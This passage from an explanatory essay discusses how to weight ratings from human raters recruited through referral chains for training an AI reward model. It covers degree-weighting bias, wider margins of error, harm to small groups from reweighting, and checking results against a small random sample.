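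The comparison is rough. The Facebook data came from 2005, and a Facebook friend is not the same as a contact who might send an invitation. Students also gave round numbers of contacts, and some reported as many as 1,000. The study tested the distribution of ties, not whether the weights improved an estimate of the students' opinions.

One plausible explanation is that the chance of joining rises with degree, but less than proportionally. Someone with 300 contacts may not receive ten times as many invitations as someone with 30, and can join only once. This affects the 1,000-person example as follows.

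| How the chance of joining depends on degree | Plain count for A | After dividing by degree |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | 46% | 41% |
| It rises with the square root of degree | 51% | 43% |
| It is proportional to degree | 58% | 46% |

The true figure is 46% in every row. Dividing by degree gives the right figure in the last row but makes the estimate worse in the first. In the middle row it reduces the error from 5 points to 3, so a correction that is too strong can still be better than none. An auditor should report both columns, because if the same answer wins in both, uncertainty about the strength of the effect matters much less.

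Berchenko and colleagues propose estimating the strength from the dates on which people joined. Their model resembles an epidemic model, in which new cases slow as fewer uninfected people remain. If well-connected people join quickly at first and then become scarce, while less connected people keep arriving, the pattern indicates how many of each there are. In simulations, half the people had 2 ties and half had 10. When the chance of joining did not depend on the number of ties, the new method correctly estimated the share with 10 ties at 50% on average, while a refined version of inverse-degree weighting gave 28%, even with the correct population size. When the chance of joining was proportional to the number of ties, inverse-degree weighting gave the correct share and the new method gave 56%.

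The new method did less well at estimating the number of students at the university, giving 3,410 instead of about 11,500. Wejnert had changed the recruitment rules partway through, and spring break interrupted the project. Both disrupt a method that relies on timing. A sample of 378 also uses up so little of the population that any slowdown would be hard to see.

#### Wider margins of error

The effective sample size of 60 in the earlier example accounts for unequal weights but not for the similarity of people in the same referral chain. *HIV Research with Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, a review of recruitment methods, describes simulations of referral sampling in 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users. The variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a random sample, and the standard confidence intervals were too narrow. The fivefold figure from Qruiser is at the lower end of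 this range.

If the same were true of AI raters, 500 people in referral chains would give only as much precision as 50 to 100 randomly chosen people, with a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points on an evenly divided question. The loss might be smaller for preferences about AI answers. Lu and colleagues found more accurate results for traits that friends did not tend to share, and friends may be less alike in their preferences about chatbot answers than in where they live. An auditor can estimate this similarity by comparing recruiters' choices with those of the people they recruited.

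Agreement between several estimators is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they can share the same errors. *Comparison of Respondent Driven Sampling Estimators to Determine HIV Prevalence* applied three estimators to a sample of 1,376 men in Moscow and found approximately equal results once the recruitment chains were long enough. All three relied on the men's own reports of how many people they knew, so any error in those reports would affect all three. In Nanjing, *Feasibility of Recruiting a Diverse Sample* reports that weighting raised an estimate of HIV prevalence from 4.6% to 6.6%. The true prevalence was unknown in both cities, so neither study could test whether weighting made the estimate more accurate.

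### How weighting can harm small groups

A correction that improves the overall estimate can make the results for a small group worse. Suppose ten raters speak a minority language, and nine have 20 ties each while the tenth has one. If each rater's weight is one divided by their number of ties, the tenth rater carries 69% of the group's weight, and the group's effective sample size is about two. A careless answer from that person could decide what the reward model learns about the language.

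Dividing by degree can also make close-knit communities more under-represented. Suppose a community makes up 5% of the population, and its members have 30 ties each, nearly all with one another. Few invitations enter from outside, so only 3 of 100 raters belong to it. If the other raters have 10 ties each, dividing by degree cuts the community's share from 3% to 1%. The weights are meant to correct for recruiting too many people with many ties, but here the project recruited too few. It could avoid this problem by starting a separate referral chain in the community and weighting those ratings to the community's known share of the population.

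Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show how averages can hide such damage. They simulated a medical prediction task 3,000 times, with groups that differed in size and in how common a condition was. They used a different kind of weights, chosen to make group membership and the condition statistically unrelated in the training data. When the condition was more common in a minority group, the model missed 36.8% of that group's cases with weighting, compared with 30.7% without it, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group.

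The weights improved a common measure of fairness by narrowing the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases. But about three-quarters of the improvement came from worse results for the minority group rather than better results for the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The pattern was similar for six kinds of model, although the size of the harm varied.

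Degree weights may not have effects of the same size, because they depend on how people joined, not on what they answered. A developer should still compare the reward model's accuracy for each group before and after weighting, on ratings kept out of training, and check the effective sample size within each group as well as overall. If a group's results rest on the equivalent of two or three people, the developer should recruit more of its members.

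### Checking against a small random sample

Every correction in this section depends on an assumption about who joined or why. The organiser can test the corrected ratings directly by asking a small random sample of the target population, say 200 people, to judge some of the same pairs of answers, and keeping their choices out of training.

If 92 of the 200 people prefer A, support is 46%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 53%, well below the unweighted figure of 58%. The votes would be about 340 times as probable under a reward model that predicts 46% support as under one that predicts 58%, so even this small sample is enough to distinguish the weighted model from the unweighted one. It is too small to distinguish 46% from the 50% that results when connected people report half of their ties. Narrowing the interval to 4 points either side would take about 600 people.

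The test should use many pairs, including some from every subject where the chatbot will rely on human taste, because weighting may work for one kind of question and fail for another. It also needs a high response rate. If only the 200 keenest of 1,000 invited people reply, the sample is no longer random and may have the same faults as the sample it is meant to check.

A developer can also use the random sample to correct the model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* presents a similar method, which trains a model on a large set of AI-generated labels and uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate and remove the AI labels' bias. The method can also adjust for differences between the kinds of answers in the two sets. A developer could replace the AI labels with referral raters' votes and use the random sample to correct them, but would then need a second random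 sample to check the result independently.

The random sample is too small to replace the main dataset, since a reward model needs comparisons on thousands of subjects. It is also hardest to obtain for the populations that most need referral recruitment, because there is no list of their members to draw from. For these populations, the best substitute is a second group recruited another way, such as through local radio or at community centres, and asked the same questions. If its answers differ from the weighted referral results, at least one of the samples is wrong. If they agree, the result is more credible, though both methods may have missed the people who know almost nobody.
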